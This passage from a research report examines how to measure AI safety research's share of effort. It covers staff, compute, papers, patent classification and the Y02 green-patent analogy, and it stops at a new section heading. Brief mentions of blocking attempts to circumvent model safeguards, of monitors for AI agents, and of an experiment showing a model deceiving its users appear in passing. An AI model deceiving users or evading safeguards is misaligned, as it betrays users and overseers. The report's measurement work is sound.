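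The choice of denominator is also a problem for headcounts. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related jobs rose from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's open positions over a year, and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's. A company with 1,000 employees might have 500 researchers, 50 of whom work on safety. If it hires 500 salespeople, safety researchers fall from 5 to 3.3 percent of staff but remain 10 percent of researchers. A measure of how companies direct their research should therefore use researchers as the denominator.

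Few companies release the necessary numbers. The Future of Life Institute asked nine companies how many technical staff their safety teams had. Five returned the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a figure ("10+"). It described the team's work as immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Z.ai is also one of the companies with no safety papers in the institute's count. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without giving their size.

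Spending combines salaries and computing power in one unit, but it also changes with prices. If a company doubles its safety researchers' pay to stop competitors from hiring them, its safety spending rises even if it does no more research. The sums that companies announce are also mostly for outsiders. The Future of Life Institute lists $7.5 million from OpenAI for a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, and a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. OpenAI's non-profit foundation has committed a combined $25 billion to curing disease and "AI resilience", with at least $1 billion due within a year of March 2026. None of these figures measures how much a company spends on its own safety research.

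### Computing power

Anthropic has disclosed more about computing power than about staff or spending. It estimates that safety used 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. If research and development took half of all the company's computing power, safety would have 3 percent of the total, the figure to compare with a proposal to reserve 25 percent of a company's computing power for safety. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. It also publishes a broader account of its progress, *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which it intends to repeat every year. One of the report's five headings is solving the technical problems of AI safety.

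Regular disclosure would be more useful than an estimate for a single week. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies keep a database of every computing job, recording the hours of chip time used and details such as the user, the type of chip and the model. Each company would then classify the jobs and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen warn that companies could easily cheat this basic version, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if they tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to verify a large cut in capability research. But if the figure means 6 percent of all the company's computing power, the error could be larger than the amount it devotes to safety.

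Someone would still have to decide which jobs count as capability research. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) contains a definition for laws or voluntary limits meant to slow AI development. Companies would have a reason to describe capability work as something else, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much as capabilities than too little. Silva and Oduro did the opposite in their first reading of conference papers, keeping doubtful papers in the safety or ethics class. The same borderline project could therefore raise the safety share of a conference's papers and lower the safety share of a company's computing power.

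Westover and Sheffield also treat work that needs little computing power as negligible. That makes sense if the aim is to slow AI development, since such work uses up little of the limit, but it makes their scheme a poor measure of safety research, much of which needs little computing power.

### When AI systems write the papers

Paper counts used to be loosely connected to effort, because a paper implied at least some weeks of a person's work. That connection is weakening. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the model had received most of its problems in a single prompt. The manuscripts covered 372 problems, so counting problems instead of manuscripts would cut the total almost in half.

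A release of this kind can far exceed a company's earlier output. Strauss and colleagues treated all research on OpenAI's website as generative AI research, and credited the company with 64 papers over five years after adjusting for authorship. Under the same rule, the 722 manuscripts would outnumber those papers by about eleven to one. Safety's share of OpenAI's output would fall sharply even though nobody had stopped working on safety.

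AI systems can also do safety research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings. They closed 97 percent of the task's performance gap in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, or about $22 per hour. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week, working far fewer hours.

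One suggestion in the January 2026 count was to weight papers by their number of authors to get closer to research effort, but this would leave out work done by AI. For *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan used Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and then checked the results. The paper would still be given the weight of one person.

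A fall in the cost per paper distorts an elasticity estimate that doesn't account for it. Suppose funding for safety research rises by 50 percent, which alone would have produced 50 percent more papers, an elasticity of 1. If AI doubles the number of papers per dollar over the same period, output triples and the measured elasticity is 2.7.

The ratio of safety to capability papers is less vulnerable, because AI's effect cancels out if it speeds up both kinds equally. But if AI doubled the number of safety papers and tripled the number of capability papers, the ratio would fall by a third without any change in priorities. The mix of topics within safety could also change, because research with a clear numerical goal, like the task in Anthropic's experiment, is probably easier to hand over to agents than governance or theory.

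Headcounts have the opposite weakness, since AI agents add nothing to a company's staff, though they do add to its use of computing power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. As agents take over more safety work, computing power should understate it less.

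## AI patents and the missing safety category

Patents are another record of what companies invent, and they cover many firms that rarely publish papers. Patent offices also sort them by subject, which let economists separate clean car engines from dirty ones. But there is no patent category for AI safety, so anyone measuring safety's share of AI patents has to build that category from classification codes and words meant for other purposes.

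### How patent offices sort inventions

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time. In exchange, the owner publishes a description detailed enough for a specialist to reproduce the invention. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Bosworth and Cardenas Rubio, 2026), a study for the British government, lists the main conditions for a patent: the invention must be new, involve an inventive step and have a practical technical use.

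Specialists at the patent office give each application one or more codes from the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC). The CPC is a more detailed version of the International Patent Classification (IPC), which the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, maintains. Both arrange technologies as a tree. WIPO's *G06N* (2025) sets out the branch for many core AI techniques, where the path to explainable AI is:

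- G covers physics.
- G06 covers computing.
- G06N covers computers built around a particular model, such as a neural network.
- G06N 5/00 covers systems that draw on stored knowledge, called knowledge-based models.
- G06N 5/04 covers the ways these systems reason.
- G06N 5/045 covers explanations of that reasoning, and with them explainable and interpretable AI.

No patent classification code means "artificial intelligence", and AI patents fall in more than one branch. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *CPC Definition* (2026) puts an invention that uses a neural network without describing the network itself only in the class for its field of use. An X-ray machine with a standard image-recognition network would therefore count as medical equipment.

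A company that wants protection in the United States, Japan and Germany may file three applications for one invention. Researchers usually count these as one **patent family**, but then an invention filed in one country counts as much as one filed in twenty. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) reports 37,808 new generative AI families in 2025. Only 3,297 of them were international, meaning they had publications in two or more jurisdictions. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of all generative AI families grew about 2.7-fold and the number of international ones 1.7-fold. If an economist attributed both increases to the same change in funding, the estimated elasticity would be nearly twice as high for all families as for international ones.

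Most patent offices publish an application 18 months after the applicant files it. WIPO therefore sees the surge of 2024 and 2025 as a delayed response to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Bosworth and Cardenas Rubio found the phrase "large language model" in only 122 of the 65,852 American AI patents they counted for January to November 2023. Economists can sort patents by filing date instead, but data for the most recent 18 months will then be incomplete.

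Even so, patents are attractive to economists. Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso (2026), in *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity*, studied four decades of patenting using PATSTAT, a database that puts records from over 90 patent offices into a common format and gives the filing date, title, abstract and codes of each application. Patents also name their owners, so economists can check whether a company filed more after its incentives changed. But when Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues (2025) linked AI patents to a database of companies in *Owning the Intelligence*, they found no information on the applicant for about 17 percent of the patents.

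A single company can also change a country's total. SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications and investment group, filed nearly 3,000 generative AI patent families in 2023, and almost all were published in 2025. Japan's yearly count rose from 398 in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, but without SoftBank it would have stayed below 1,000. An economist who overlooked this might attribute the nearly tenfold increase to a Japanese policy.

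### Four ways to find an AI patent

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) applied four methods to the patents the USPTO granted between 1990 and 2019.

The simplest method was a keyword search for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision" in each patent's title, abstract, description and claims (the statements that define what the patent legally protects). If the list leaves out a term, the search can miss a whole subfield.

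Another method counts a patent as AI if it cites at least one scientific paper that the Web of Science database classifies as AI. Applicants and examiners cite papers to describe an invention's background or to show what was already known. This method misses AI patents that cite no scientific papers, and only about a third of US patents granted in 2019 cited any.

WIPO's 2019 method identifies AI patents using keywords and classification codes. Some of these are enough on their own to identify a patent as AI, while others count only in combination. They cover techniques such as deep learning, functions such as computer vision, and fields of use such as health.

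The USPTO trained a classifier to recognise eight components of AI:

- machine learning
- evolutionary computation
- natural language processing
- speech
- vision
- knowledge processing
- planning and control
- AI hardware

None of the components covers safety. "Control" here means steering machines and processes, not preventing harm from an AI system that resists its developers. For each component, USPTO staff assembled a "seed" of clear examples, choosing patents that several classification systems placed in the relevant area. They then drew an "anti-seed" at random from patents with no link to the seed. The classifier learned to distinguish the two groups using the patents' abstracts, claims and citations.

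| Method | AI patents, 1990–2019 | Share of all patents found by any method | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 67,187 | 9% | 16% |
| WIPO | 158,652 | 22% | 14% |
| Citations to AI papers | 178,004 | 24% | 15% |
| USPTO classifier | 595,047 | 81% | 13% |

All four methods agreed on only 10,859 patents. Hötte and colleagues give this as 1.36 percent, although it is 1.48 percent of the 735,565 patents that at least one method found. This low share exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, because the keyword search found so few patents that the overlap could not have exceeded 9 percent. But only 16 percent of the keyword patents were also found by all three other methods. The USPTO classifier found by far the most patents but still missed about 140,500 that another method found.

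The methods also produce different recent trends, with growth speeding up by the end of the period under the keyword and WIPO methods and slowing down under the other two. An economist testing whether a policy from the mid-2010s encouraged AI invention could therefore get opposite answers from the same patent records. Because AI has no clear definition, Hötte and colleagues don't name a best method and recommend using several.

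Estimates of AI's share of patents can differ as much between two keyword lists as between two methods. Bosworth and Cardenas Rubio used 41 keywords, none of which concerns safety. One of them, "algorithm", appeared in 43,018 of their 65,852 AI patents for 2023. By their count, AI's share of US patents rose from 5.2 percent in 2014 to 20.3 percent in 2023. With Hötte and colleagues' keywords, the share was only about 3 percent in 2019.

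### A newer classifier with the same eight labels

Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, tried to improve on the USPTO's classifier. They took PatentSBERTa, a language model already trained on patent text, and trained it further on the USPTO's seed and anti-seed examples. They report 97.0 percent precision and 91.3 percent recall, compared with 40.5 and 37.5 percent for the USPTO's model.

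The real improvement is probably smaller. Fang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the seed and anti-seed examples to test their model. These are mostly easy cases, because a randomly chosen patent from outside the seed's network usually has nothing to do with AI. The USPTO's figures appear to come from its own test, and if that test included more borderline patents, the two sets of results aren't comparable.

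Fang and colleagues' other checks are more persuasive. They compared patents that only one of the two classifiers labelled as AI with patents that both labelled as AI. The patents labelled only by the new model were closer to the shared set in citations and vocabulary than those labelled only by the other classifier. The new model identified 876,668 American AI patents from 1976 to 2023 and 651,630 Chinese ones from 2010 to 2023.

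For measuring safety's share of AI patents, the new model mainly improves the denominator, the count of all AI patents. It assigns patents to the same eight subfields, so a tool for inspecting neural networks would probably still count as machine learning. Someone could train a similar model to recognise safety patents, but people would first have to find and label examples by hand, because there are no existing codes for safety like the ones the USPTO used to assemble its seed examples.

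### How WIPO divides generative AI

WIPO's 2026 report sorts generative AI patents by type of model and type of data. For 2025, it counted over 14,100 patent families on large language models and 5,245 on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older way of producing images. By data type, it counted over 13,800 families for images and video and nearly 11,800 for text. Neither set of categories separates safety patents from others. A method for stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon would count under language models and text, as would a method for improving its humor.

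The 2026 report builds on WIPO's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which also sorts patents into 21 areas of application, from life sciences to agriculture. The closest to safety is "security", with 2,226 patent families between 2014 and 2023. But WIPO's search terms included surveillance, biometrics, computer forensics and cybersecurity, so the category mostly covers uses of AI to protect other things. Around 29,900 families fit no specific application and went into a category for software and everything else, where many general safety methods would probably end up.

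WIPO's 2024 report discusses "responsible AI", including bias, human oversight, monitoring and resistance to attack, but doesn't count patents on any of these. WIPO used 97 prompts to help find generative AI patents. One was for generative AI used in "AI understanding" and another was for fact-checking, but none mentioned safety or alignment.

Such gaps exist partly because patent offices create a class only once a concept has become popular. They can create a category that cuts across existing classes, as they did with a tag for climate technologies.

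### Codes that could stand in for safety

The G06N branch has two codes close to subjects that ETO counts as safety, 5/045 for explainable and interpretable AI and 3/094 for adversarial learning. Both entered the IPC in 2023, and Patent Classification Explorer's *G06N 5/045* shows that the CPC also has the explainability code.

Patent offices introduced many neural network subgroups in 2023, and WIPO noted in 2024 that the offices were still reclassifying older publications into them. If older patents are missing from a new code, its yearly counts will show a rise around 2023 even if inventors' interests didn't change.

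The explainability code, G06N 5/045, is also incomplete. It belongs to the branch for knowledge-based models, such as systems that reason from explicit rules, while much recent interpretability research concerns neural networks. The USPTO's definitions place a knowledge-based model that explains a neural network under G06N 3/042, and a neural network that explains another under G06N 3/045. A search for 5/045 alone could miss both kinds of patent. Adding everything in 3/045 would bring in transformers, the design behind most large language models, and therefore a great deal of capability research. The codes are also easy to confuse. WIPO's 2024 report lists 3/045 under the title of 3/0455, which covers encoder-decoder networks.

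Even a complete set of explainability patents would be a doubtful substitute for a safety category. For example, a bank might patent software that tells customers why they were refused a loan. ETO's broad definition could count that as safety, but Silva and Oduro would call it ethics, because the explanation is for people affected by a decision.

"Adversarial learning" is ambiguous in another way. It can mean training a model on deliberately misleading inputs to make it harder to fool, which many definitions count as safety. But WIPO also describes GANs as a form of adversarial training, because one network produces fake images while another tries to detect them. GANs fall under the code for generative networks, 3/0475, but a patent can have several codes, and the title of the adversarial learning code, 3/094, doesn't exclude them. GAN patent families more than doubled between 2023 and 2025,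 from 2,370 to 5,245. If examiners also gave many of them the adversarial learning code, their growth would have raised any safety share based on that code.

Searching for security codes such as G06F 21, which covers protecting computers and data, would find methods for preventing model theft, but also ordinary password systems. Requiring a G06N code as well would remove most of the password systems but keep neural networks that detect computer viruses. These inventions use AI to secure computers, and don't necessarily make AI itself safer.

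### Labelling the claims

The alternative is to classify patents by their text, as the AI Safety Research Tracker did with conference papers. WIPO's procedure for generative AI could be a template. WIPO began with broad searches to miss as little as possible, then used a trained classifier to discard irrelevant patents. In a sample check, the classifier had a precision of 80 percent and a recall of 90 percent. For safety, a large language model given a written definition could discard the irrelevant patents.

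A classifier should use the claims as well as the abstract, because the claims define what the owner can stop others from doing, while a description can mention safety as one of a dozen benefits. But applicants have reason to word claims broadly, and WIPO found that many generative AI patents use generic terms without defining the underlying technology. A hypothetical claim to "a method of updating a neural network according to a ranking of its outputs" might describe training on human feedback, but it wouldn't show whether the goal was a safer chatbot or a more entertaining one.

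The word "safety" can mislead too, because in patents it often concerns physical products. In *Exploring Patent Pools as a Regulatory Tool for Managing AI-Related Patents*, a study for the Japan Patent Office, Kasap (2026) identified patents meant to make automated vehicles and medical devices safe and secure. ETO's definition would cover a method for keeping a car's vision system reliable in fog, but the Tracker's probably would not, because the Tracker reserves its safety class for advanced systems and misalignment.

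Even a small error rate could make the count of safety patents unreliable. WIPO reports more than 435,000 new AI patent families in 2025. If nearly all of them are unrelated to safety, a one percent false-positive rate would put over 4,000 irrelevant families in the safety class each year.

### What anyone has counted so far

No patent office or research group appears to have published a count of AI safety patents. ETO's tables on AI safety cover only articles, as does its *Who cares about trust*, which found 29,858 articles on trustworthy AI in eighteen citation clusters. *Utility patents granted in artificial intelligence, machine learning, autonomy, and related advances*, from the US government's science statistics agency, NCSES, puts all of those technologies in one category.

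Kasap's study identifies patents and applications in Japan, the United States and Europe on AI bias, safety, security, robustness, human oversight and risk management. It shows that such patents exist, but not how common they are. Kasap didn't need to know that, because the aim was to find inventions that owners could license together to small companies.

The nearest thing to a count of safety patents is one for explainable AI. *Explainable AI Patent Landscape in 2026*, by PatSnap, which sells patent search software, gives 5,644 patent families. Even if all of them had been published in 2025, they would have made up only 1.3 percent of that year's AI families by WIPO's count. The true share is probably much lower because the patents appeared over many years, though PatSnap and WIPO may define AI patents differently.

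PatSnap names India as the leading place to file explainable AI patents, which is a reason for caution about its data. In WIPO's data on generative AI, inventors in China account for over 43,000 of the roughly 56,000 patent families published in 2024 and 2025, and India ranks fifth. Indian universities may have specialised in explainability, or PatSnap's search may have missed many Chinese patents. PatSnap also lists "patent assertion vehicles" among the top applicants. These organisations hold patents mainly to license them or sue over them, so their filings are a poor measure of research activity.

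### Why so little safety work becomes a patent

Even a perfect classifier would find only the safety research that someone had tried to patent. Much safety research appears in papers and blog posts, and inventors generally can't patent what is already public. American law gives them a year to file after their own disclosure, but in most of Europe publication usually rules out a patent immediately. A university can file first and publish afterwards, but that costs money and makes sense mainly if someone might pay for a licence.

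Other work would be hard to patent. An experiment showing that a model deceives its users is a discovery about that model, a theorem about rational agents has no direct technical use, and governance research doesn't produce an invention. A filter for dangerous requests or a tool for monitoring an AI agent would be easier to patent. A patent count would therefore overrepresent safety work that is close to a product and include very little research on threats from future systems.

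Companies also have less reason to patent safety methods than capability methods. A patent is valuable because it keeps competitors from using an invention, but a safety researcher may want every competitor to use their method. Technical standards can also make a patent valuable by requiring companies to use the patented method, as happens with mobile phones. Kasap's interviews suggest that this will be less common with AI safety standards, because companies can satisfy them in many ways.

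Companies that keep their research secret leave both safety and capability work out of the patent record. OpenAI had 35 patent filings worldwide by late 2025, compared with Alphabet's 1,083 patent families on generative AI alone. WIPO suggests that OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and speed. The patents OpenAI does have cover product features such as code generation and text editing. WIPO's list of the 25 largest owners of generative AI patents includes State Grid and Bosch, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. A patent-based estimate of safety's share of AI research would therefore largely miss the companies that most proposals for more safety research are aimed at.

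Together, these reasons suggest that patents understate safety's share of research, while company publications may overstate it. Take an imaginary company with 1,000 research projects, 100 of them on safety. It publishes half of its safety projects and a tenth of its capability projects, and patents 2 percent of the safety projects and a tenth of the capability ones:

| | Safety | Capability | Safety share |
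|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Published | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Patented | 2 | 90 | 2% |

If a company is more likely to publish safety projects than capability projects and less likely to patent them, the true safety share of its research lies between the safety share of its patents and that of its papers. Researchers could use these two shares as lower and upper limits if they applied the same definition of safety to both. The limits would often be very wide, as they are here, and nobody has measured whether companies publish and patent this way.

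An elasticity calculated from patents could be too high or too low. For example, if a charity's grants raised funding for safety research by 50 percent, and universities responded with 20 percent more papers but no more patents, the elasticity would be about 0.45 for papers and zero for patents.

Regulation could instead increase the number of safety patents. The European Union's AI Act treats automated vehicles and AI-enabled medical devices as high-risk, and Kasap expects their makers to face substantial compliance costs. That gives other companies a reason to sell them compliance tools, and to patent methods they would once have published or kept secret. If companies patented 4 percent of their safety projects rather than 2 percent, the number of safety patents would double without any additional research.

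## Green patents: what a working category made possible

Patent offices have no class for AI safety, but they have had one for climate technologies since 2010. The European Patent Office (EPO) adds a code beginning with Y02 to patents that help limit climate change or adapt to it, such as those for wind turbines, batteries or better home insulation. The tag lets anyone calculate the green share of patents, just as one would calculate the safety share of papers. In its annual report for 2015, the EPO put the green share at over 6 percent of the world's inventions, up from 2 percent, and took the steady rise since the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 as a sign that climate policy had worked. But a rising share doesn't show what caused the rise, so economists looked for the cause by comparing green patents with energy prices.

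### How the EPO assigns the tag

The tag grew out of a project on trade. The International Centre for Trade and Sustainable Development wanted to know what stopped clean technologies from spreading between countries, and a classification scheme was one of the first results (Saez, *New Classification Scheme For Clean Energy Patents To Facilitate Technology Transfer*, 2009). The first version had two subclasses and about 17,000 patents (Patent Librarian, *New ECLA Codes for Green Technologies*, 2010). Experts at the European Patent Office (EPO) chose the categories with outside partners, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (EPO, *Climate change mitigation technologies*).

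A Y02 code shows what an invention is good for and supplements the ordinary codes, which show what the invention is. Under the official notes to the Cooperative Patent Classification, a document can receive a Y02 code only if it already has another code, which it keeps. A patent for a car battery therefore stays classified under batteries and gains a Y02 code as well.

To tag patents without reading every one, examiners write search rules that combine classification codes with keywords, as the EPO's *Updates on Y02 and Y04S* explains, and the office runs these rules over its collection. *Economic complexity and the sustainability transition* (2023) notes that the office can re-run the rules periodically, so a new category also covers old patents. ETO similarly combined 83 rough rules to label safety articles, but the EPO keeps its rules secret. Khan, Bergquist and colleagues report in *WIPO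 IPC-Green Technology Concordance* that AI has assigned the tags since August 2022. They describe the earlier process as manual, so examiners may also have judged some patents one by one.

### How good the tag is

Published checks cover only parts of the scheme. For *The rise of science in low-carbon energy technologies* (2020), researchers read the oldest patents in each class of low-carbon energy and found that most belonged there.

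Santarlasci, Rungi and Zinilli (2025), in *Seeing Through Green*, reached a much harsher verdict on three official green lists combined, including Y02. They asked two chatbots for environmental expressions, added words that appear in similar contexts, and searched patent titles and abstracts for all these terms. Only 18.5 percent of the officially green patents matched, as did 2.9 percent of patents outside the lists. Because about 88 percent of all patents are outside the lists, the matches there make up about 2.6 percent of all patents, compared with about 2.5 percent for the matches inside. If the word search is right, the official lists miss about half of all green inventions, and about four-fifths of the patents they include aren't green.

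The word search is probably the less accurate method in many of these cases. It accepted a patent on pollinating crops with male bees because its title contains "eco-friendly", and it could miss a patent on an improved turbine blade if the abstract describes only the blade's shape. But some of the errors it found are real. One code on an official list covers both exhaust systems that reduce pollution and parts that make an engine more powerful by burning more fuel.

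Official lists also disagree with one another. Khan and colleagues applied the EPO's scheme and two others, from WIPO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), to patents from 2021 to 2023. They found 2.4 million patent families that at least one scheme counted as green, but all three schemes agreed on only 11.3 percent of these.

The tag also changes over time. The EPO added waste treatment and industrial production in 2015, then adaptation and computing in 2018, and *Classification as Search Infrastructure* (2026) dates another major overhaul to August 2020. Barbieri, Hötte and Persoon (2025), in *The evolving boundary of green technology*, measured the effect by comparing the 2019 and 2023 editions of the patent database PATSTAT for inventions from 1980 to 2016. They found that 151,617 patent families already in the database had gained the green tag, adding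 about 9 percent to the green total. Another 175,732 green families were new to the later edition, mostly from Japan, China and South Korea.

These changes affect trends, so economists could reach different conclusions about whether green invention slumped after 2012 depending on which edition of the database they use. In the 2019 edition, the number of green inventions filed in at least two countries peaks around 2012 and then declines. In the 2023 edition, the decline is weaker and the number rises again around 2015.

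### Popp's study of energy prices

Economists were studying energy-saving patents before the tag existed. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to test whether higher energy prices lead to more energy-saving inventions. Higher prices increase demand for these inventions, but inventors also need ideas to build on, so Popp used citations between patents to estimate how useful the existing knowledge was. Both prices and knowledge had strong effects, and leaving out knowledge distorted the estimates.

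Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, put Popp's short-run elasticity at 0.06, which means that a 10 percent rise in energy prices would increase the share of energy-saving inventions in all patents by only about 0.6 percent. They also pointed out that Popp used national US totals, so a recession or anything else that affected both energy prices and invention could be mistaken for an effect of prices.

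### Clean, dirty and grey engines

Aghion and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing car-industry inventors who faced different fuel prices in the same year. They sorted the inventors' patents into three classes:

| Class | What the patents cover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles | A power supply for an electric vehicle |
| Dirty | Combustion engines and their parts, such as pistons and starters | A twelve-cylinder engine |
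| Grey | Ways to make combustion engines use less fuel | A device that controls fuel injection |

They chose ordinary technical codes instead of the Y02 tag itself. For the clean class they drew on OECD work, and for the grey class on the EPO's work on Y02 and interviews with car engineers.

They counted only "triadic" patents, meaning inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States. This removes most inventions of little value and holds every country to the same standard. It left 6,419 clean patents and 18,652 dirty ones from 1978 to 2005, counting grey patents as dirty. Barbieri and colleagues found that the filter removes 93 percent of green families. But it almost eliminates the problem of countries that enter the database late, since those countries accounted for only 41 of the triadic green families in the 2023 edition.

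### A fuel price for each company

Fuel prices differ between countries mainly because taxes do, and car companies sell in different countries. An American tax increase matters more to General Motors than to Toyota. Aghion and colleagues therefore calculated a separate fuel price for each company:

ln(company's fuel price) = sum over countries of (country's weight × ln(country's fuel price))

A country's weight is the fraction of the company's patents filed there, on the theory that companies seek protection where they expect to sell. Take a company with 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany. If the American price rises by 10 percent and the German price stays the same, the company's price rises by about 6.6 percent. For a company with the opposite mix, it rises by only 3.2 percent. (The study also gives larger economies more weight, which this example leaves out.)

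The weights come from patents filed between 1965 and 1985, and the analysis covers 1986 to 2005, so a company's reaction to later prices can't influence its own weights. For a few large carmakers, Aghion and colleagues compared the weights with actual sales and found that they mostly matched well.

### The regression and its results

The equation for clean patents is, in simplified form,

clean patents = exp(β × ln(last year's fuel price) + knowledge + other controls + year effect) × company effect + error

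The equation for dirty patents has the same form. Because the fuel price enters as a logarithm inside an exponential, β is the elasticity. The year effect accounts for events that affect all companies at once, such as a worldwide recession, and the company effect accounts for lasting differences between companies. "Knowledge" includes a company's own past clean and dirty patents, which lose 20 percent of their weight each year. It also includes the past clean and dirty patents of other companies in the countries where the company's inventors work.

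The elasticity of patenting with respect to fuel price is 0.97 for clean patents and −0.57 for dirty ones. If fuel prices rise 10 percent, a company files about 10 percent more clean patents and 5 percent fewer dirty ones. The ratio of clean to dirty patents therefore has an elasticity of 1.54. A similar estimate for safety and capability research would be useful.

Past research also affects how much a company patents. A company with 10 percent more accumulated clean patents files about 3 percent more new ones, and for dirty patents the figure is over 5 percent. In simulations by Aghion and colleagues, clean knowledge would not catch up with dirty knowledge until well after 2030 if fuel prices stayed at their 2005 level. A permanent 40 percent increase in fuel prices would bring that forward to 2020.

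Higher electricity prices were associated with fewer clean patents, as one would expect if companies were responding to the cost of running each kind of car. If growing concern about the climate had instead caused both higher fuel taxes and more clean research, it should also have pushed up electricity prices, and higher electricity prices would have been associated with more clean patents.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A second way of handling lasting differences between companies gives elasticities of 0.67 for clean patents and −0.62 for dirty ones. A third gives 0.19 for clean patents, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and −2.50 for dirty ones. Aghion and colleagues distrust the third method because it requires an assumption that can't hold when past patents help to explain current ones.

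### Where the grey patents go

Higher fuel prices affect grey research in two opposite ways. They make fuel-saving engines more attractive to buyers, but they also encourage buyers to give up combustion engines altogether. The environmental effect of grey research is ambiguous too, because a more efficient engine makes driving cheaper and may sell more cars that burn fuel.

Aghion and colleagues first counted grey patents as dirty, then gave them a class of their own. To compare their results with earlier research, they also combined grey with clean:

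| Where grey patents go | Elasticity of the wanted class | Elasticity of the unwanted class | Elasticity of the ratio (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With dirty | 0.97 | −0.57 | 1.54 |
| In their own class | 0.85 | −0.83 | 1.68 |
| With clean | 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.83 | 1.2 to 1.4 |

Moving the grey patents from dirty to clean cuts the elasticity of the wanted class by 40 to 60 percent. The ratio changes less, because purely dirty research responds strongly to prices under either classification. The difference in classification also explains part of an apparent dispute between studies. Crabb and Johnson's *Fueling the innovative process*, which treats fuel-saving car technology as the wanted kind, reports an elasticity of about 0.4, in line with the bottom row.

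That row contains a range because the mix of clean and grey patents changed over the years. Grey patents on their own have an elasticity of 0.28, which is indistinguishable from zero. The combined class has an elasticity of about 0.4 when clean patents make up a fifth of it, and about 0.6 when they make up over half. The elasticity of a mixed class can therefore rise for years even if the elasticity of each kind of research stays the same.

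Classifying even one technology differently can change the estimates. Hybrid cars have both an electric motor and a combustion engine, so they could count as clean or grey. When Aghion and colleagues moved them from clean to grey, the elasticity of clean patents fell from 0.85 to 0.57 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The elasticity of grey patents fell by more, so the gap between the two classes grew slightly.

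With grey patents in a separate class, the study also found that public research subsidies had a small positive effect on those patents, with an elasticity of 0.08, but no detectable effect on clean or purely dirty ones. This makes sense because most of the subsidies were for energy efficiency. With only two classes, the study had found no effect of subsidies.

### Whether AI safety could have a similar tag

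The car study relied on physical differences between technologies, stable patent codes, examiners with no stake in the result, and many companies facing different prices. AI safety research only partly meets each of these conditions.

A specialist can tell an electric motor from a piston engine by their parts, without knowing why anyone built them. People can also measure how much fuel a car burns. AI safety research often lacks such markers. Training on human feedback, for instance, can serve either safety or capability, and safety has no measure equivalent to miles per gallon.

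The green category, like AI safety, groups technologies by purpose. Khan and colleagues give the example of a wind turbine and a car battery, which work on entirely different principles. People still disagree about whether nuclear power is green. WIPO's new green list handles such disputes by favouring technologies that at least two existing schemes include and leaving out those with significant dual uses. A safety tag could also start with a core, such as tools for inspecting a model's internals and monitors for AI agents, and put feedback training in a grey class. The core would leave out a lot of safety research, but economists could at least estimate how research within it responds to funding.

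Car buyers usually choose between a clean car and a dirty one, which is why higher fuel prices encourage clean research and discourage dirty research. Tagging patents as safety research would not make safety and capability research compete in this way. An AI developer often puts both into the same product, so a policy that increased one might leave the other unchanged or increase it too.

Keeping a category consistent over time may be easier than it looks. The Y02 tag has changed repeatedly, but the EPO applies its changes to old patents, so any single edition of the database classifies patents from all years in roughly the same way. A language model could similarly reclassify old AI papers when the definition of safety research changes.

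Old papers pose a harder problem, because the purpose of a technique can change. Most changes to the definition of green patents added inventions, especially batteries and other energy storage, and Barbieri and colleagues found very few patents that lost their green status. In AI, techniques also stop counting as safety research as they become ordinary product engineering, as feedback training largely has. Today's definition could therefore exclude a 2018 paper whose authors did the work for safety reasons.

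Examiners classify patents so that other people can find them, and they gain nothing if fuel taxes encourage clean research. The inventors in the car study had no reason to aim for a green label either, because all their patents date from before the EPO introduced Y02. This protection is weaker now, and Santarlasci and colleagues warn that companies may patent minor design changes to look green.

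Many of the people who count safety research want more of it, and researchers may relabel their work as safety once grants depend on the label. An independent body could still apply a published definition to papers written before any funder used it, which would let economists study past funding.

The main obstacle is that AI has no equivalent of the fuel price. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and they sell to much the same world market, so there are few differences in incentives to compare. Universities are more promising, because there are thousands of research groups under different national funders. But a safety grant goes only to a group that applied for it, often because the group already wanted to do the work, whereas a fuel tax affects every carmaker that sells in a country. The number of safety papers is less of a problem. The average company or inventor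 in the car study filed only 0.08 clean patents a year, and the study needed just a few thousand in total. ETO has labelled far more safety articles than that.

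## Papers that serve safety and capability at once

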